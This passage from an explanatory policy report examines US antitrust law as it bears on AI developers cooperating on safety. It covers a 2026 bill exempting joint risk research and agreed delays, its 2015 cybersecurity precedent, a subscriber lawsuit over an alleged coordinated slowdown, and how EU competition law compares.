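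Schnabel and Crane describe two uses for such delays. If several American companies have similarly capable models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them to copy its abilities, so limiting early access works only if all the companies do it. Companies might also want to give the government 90 days to examine a new model instead of the 30 in a recent executive order, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors.

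A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill counts a purpose as exclusive if no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. The company would have to show that its defence was more likely than not to be true, which is the usual civil standard. Customers could still sue, and the company might spend years in litigation before a court accepted its defence. The purpose test may also be hard to pass. Companies that share evidence of Chinese copying are protecting their own revenue as well as national security, and a court would have to decide whether the commercial motive was insubstantial.

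The bill's limits on information sharing are fairly strict. A company that receives information must use it only for a covered purpose and have internal controls to prevent other uses. Companies can't use the exchange to fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts or compare costs.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any cooperation that violated the antitrust laws. The court could stop it even if the companies had acted in good faith, provided the Justice Department showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A department worried about China could argue that an American pause would have this effect by letting Chinese developers catch up.

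The bill would clearly cover joint studies of hacking or loss of control, but a joint study of unemployment or mass persuasion would mostly fall outside it. Outside evaluators could take part on the same terms as developers. The bill doesn't require companies to publish anything they learn together, so they could produce a shared assessment that only they ever see.

### How far the 2015 precedent goes

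Schnabel and Crane present the bill as an extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had hesitated to warn competitors about hackers because their lawyers advised caution. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of this kind. Uncertainty persisted, and 20 months later Congress provided that exchanging such information for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation" of antitrust law. Schnabel and Crane think the act may not have changed much about what was legal but made the law far clearer.

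The new bill repeats that phrase and borrows several definitions from the 2015 act. But that act covers information and assistance, and doesn't allow competitors to agree to delay their products, so it is a good precedent for protecting joint research but a weak one for protecting a joint pause. Supporters sometimes emphasise the less controversial part of the bill. A Google vice-president, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised it for giving companies clear rules on sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks, and did not mention delays.

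The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) has nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google, software trade associations, the advocacy group Encode AI and the Law Reform Institute as supporters. Schnabel and Crane are defending a text they helped to shape, because they developed an earlier proposal through that institute, which also advised the bill's sponsors.

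### The attempt to use the defence bill

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, one of the sponsors of the July bill, proposed an earlier version of the exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an amendment to the annual defence policy bill. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to that bill because Congress passes it every year. The earlier version would have given officials more control. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and either could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were not acting in good faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill gives the FTC no role and leaves those judgements to a court, which makes the protection more reliable for companies but harder for officials to take away from those that abuse it.

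Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The bill then met opposition for other reasons. In mid-July, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on it, partly because they opposed the war with Iran, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that on 12 November Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology shared with Israel. The bill's contents were therefore still in dispute, and it was unclear whether they would include an exemption for AI companies.

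### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the US. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

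They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to back a global effort. They argue that a joint slowdown gives subscribers less for their money.

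The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to private companies choosing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety.

The companies had not commented when Huamani wrote the next day, and no formal answer or ruling seems to have been reported since. The plaintiffs' first difficulty will be showing that there was an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such complaints to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Three executives who endorse a rival's proposal on the day he publishes it might be accepting an invitation or just stating an opinion. The plaintiffs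 would also have to show that progress slowed and that subscribers lost something as a result.

If the case survives those questions, it could be the first to test an agreement among AI companies to be more careful than the law requires. Even if it fails, company lawyers will probably cite it as a reason for executives to say less in public about steps they would take if their rivals took them too. That would hurt joint fact-finding, which depends on parties stating openly which evidence would change their decisions.

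### Exemption, guidance or neither

The administration supports some cooperation between AI companies, and in April 2026 it promised to help them coordinate against distillation by foreign competitors. But it has been hostile to a joint slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in October the administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

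The carmakers' history shows why officials are suspicious. But a pause among the leading developers would not necessarily protect them from competition, since smaller developers outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. The suspicion is more justified if the companies get an antitrust exemption together with rules that are expensive to follow and apply to everyone, because they could then set their own pace while the rules kept new competitors out.

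Felstead also opposes a general exemption and thinks the concentration of the AI industry is a real concern. He would amend the research act to permit restrictions on output that companies can show will reduce a risk, under a process that is "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable". The July bill allows a court to review an agreement, but it has no time limit and keeps the notices secret. Adding an expiry date and publishing a summary of each notice would answer some of the administration's objections without making the bill much less useful.

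On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which reports antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, quoted them anonymously and did not say how many there were. It reported that most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One noted that industries had often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance, saying that developers had shown they would not put safety first. One who favoured guidance feared that Congress might write a rule that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies could amend guidance more easily.

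Schnabel and Crane want guidance too, but say it can't protect companies from private plaintiffs or from claims under state law. The September lawsuit supports their point, because customers brought it and no agency was involved. Guidance also can't overrule *Professional Engineers*. One of the Chamber's experts thought the decision arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety against a loss of competition.

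This suggests that, for the four-step project, the experts' preference for guidance is reasonable up to the point where the companies agree to delay a product. Courts would probably uphold a carefully designed exchange of methods and test results even without guidance, but guidance would encourage lawyers to allow it. If the agencies stated that rivals may send unpublished results to an independent evaluator, and described the precautions they expect, most of the legal obstacles to a joint study would disappear. An agreed delay would need an act of Congress, either an exemption or a direct order to stop.

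### How EU law compares

EU competition law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission treated the German carmakers' understanding about cleaning diesel exhaust as unlawful by its nature. But the EU treaty contains a general exception that American law lacks. An agreement is lawful if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. The companies have to prove that they meet all four conditions. The defence in the American bill also puts the burden of proof on the companies, but the EU exception applies to every industry and doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

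EU law also has a safe harbour, a rule that declares specified conduct lawful in advance, for joint research. It covers competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, which might exclude two leading AI developers. As Felstead notes, the EU considers joint research most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Like the American research act, the safe harbour does not cover agreements to limit output.

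The first two steps of the project would therefore probably be lawful in Europe, particularly if the evaluator kept each company's results confidential, as the Commission's letter to the carmakers advised for demand data. Developers that agreed to delay their models could argue that the delay would make consumers safer, but they would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. If they failed, the Commission could fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide annual sales. An American exemption would not protect them from these fines, so companies that sell their models in both places would need to comply with both sets of antitrust rules before agreeing to a pause.
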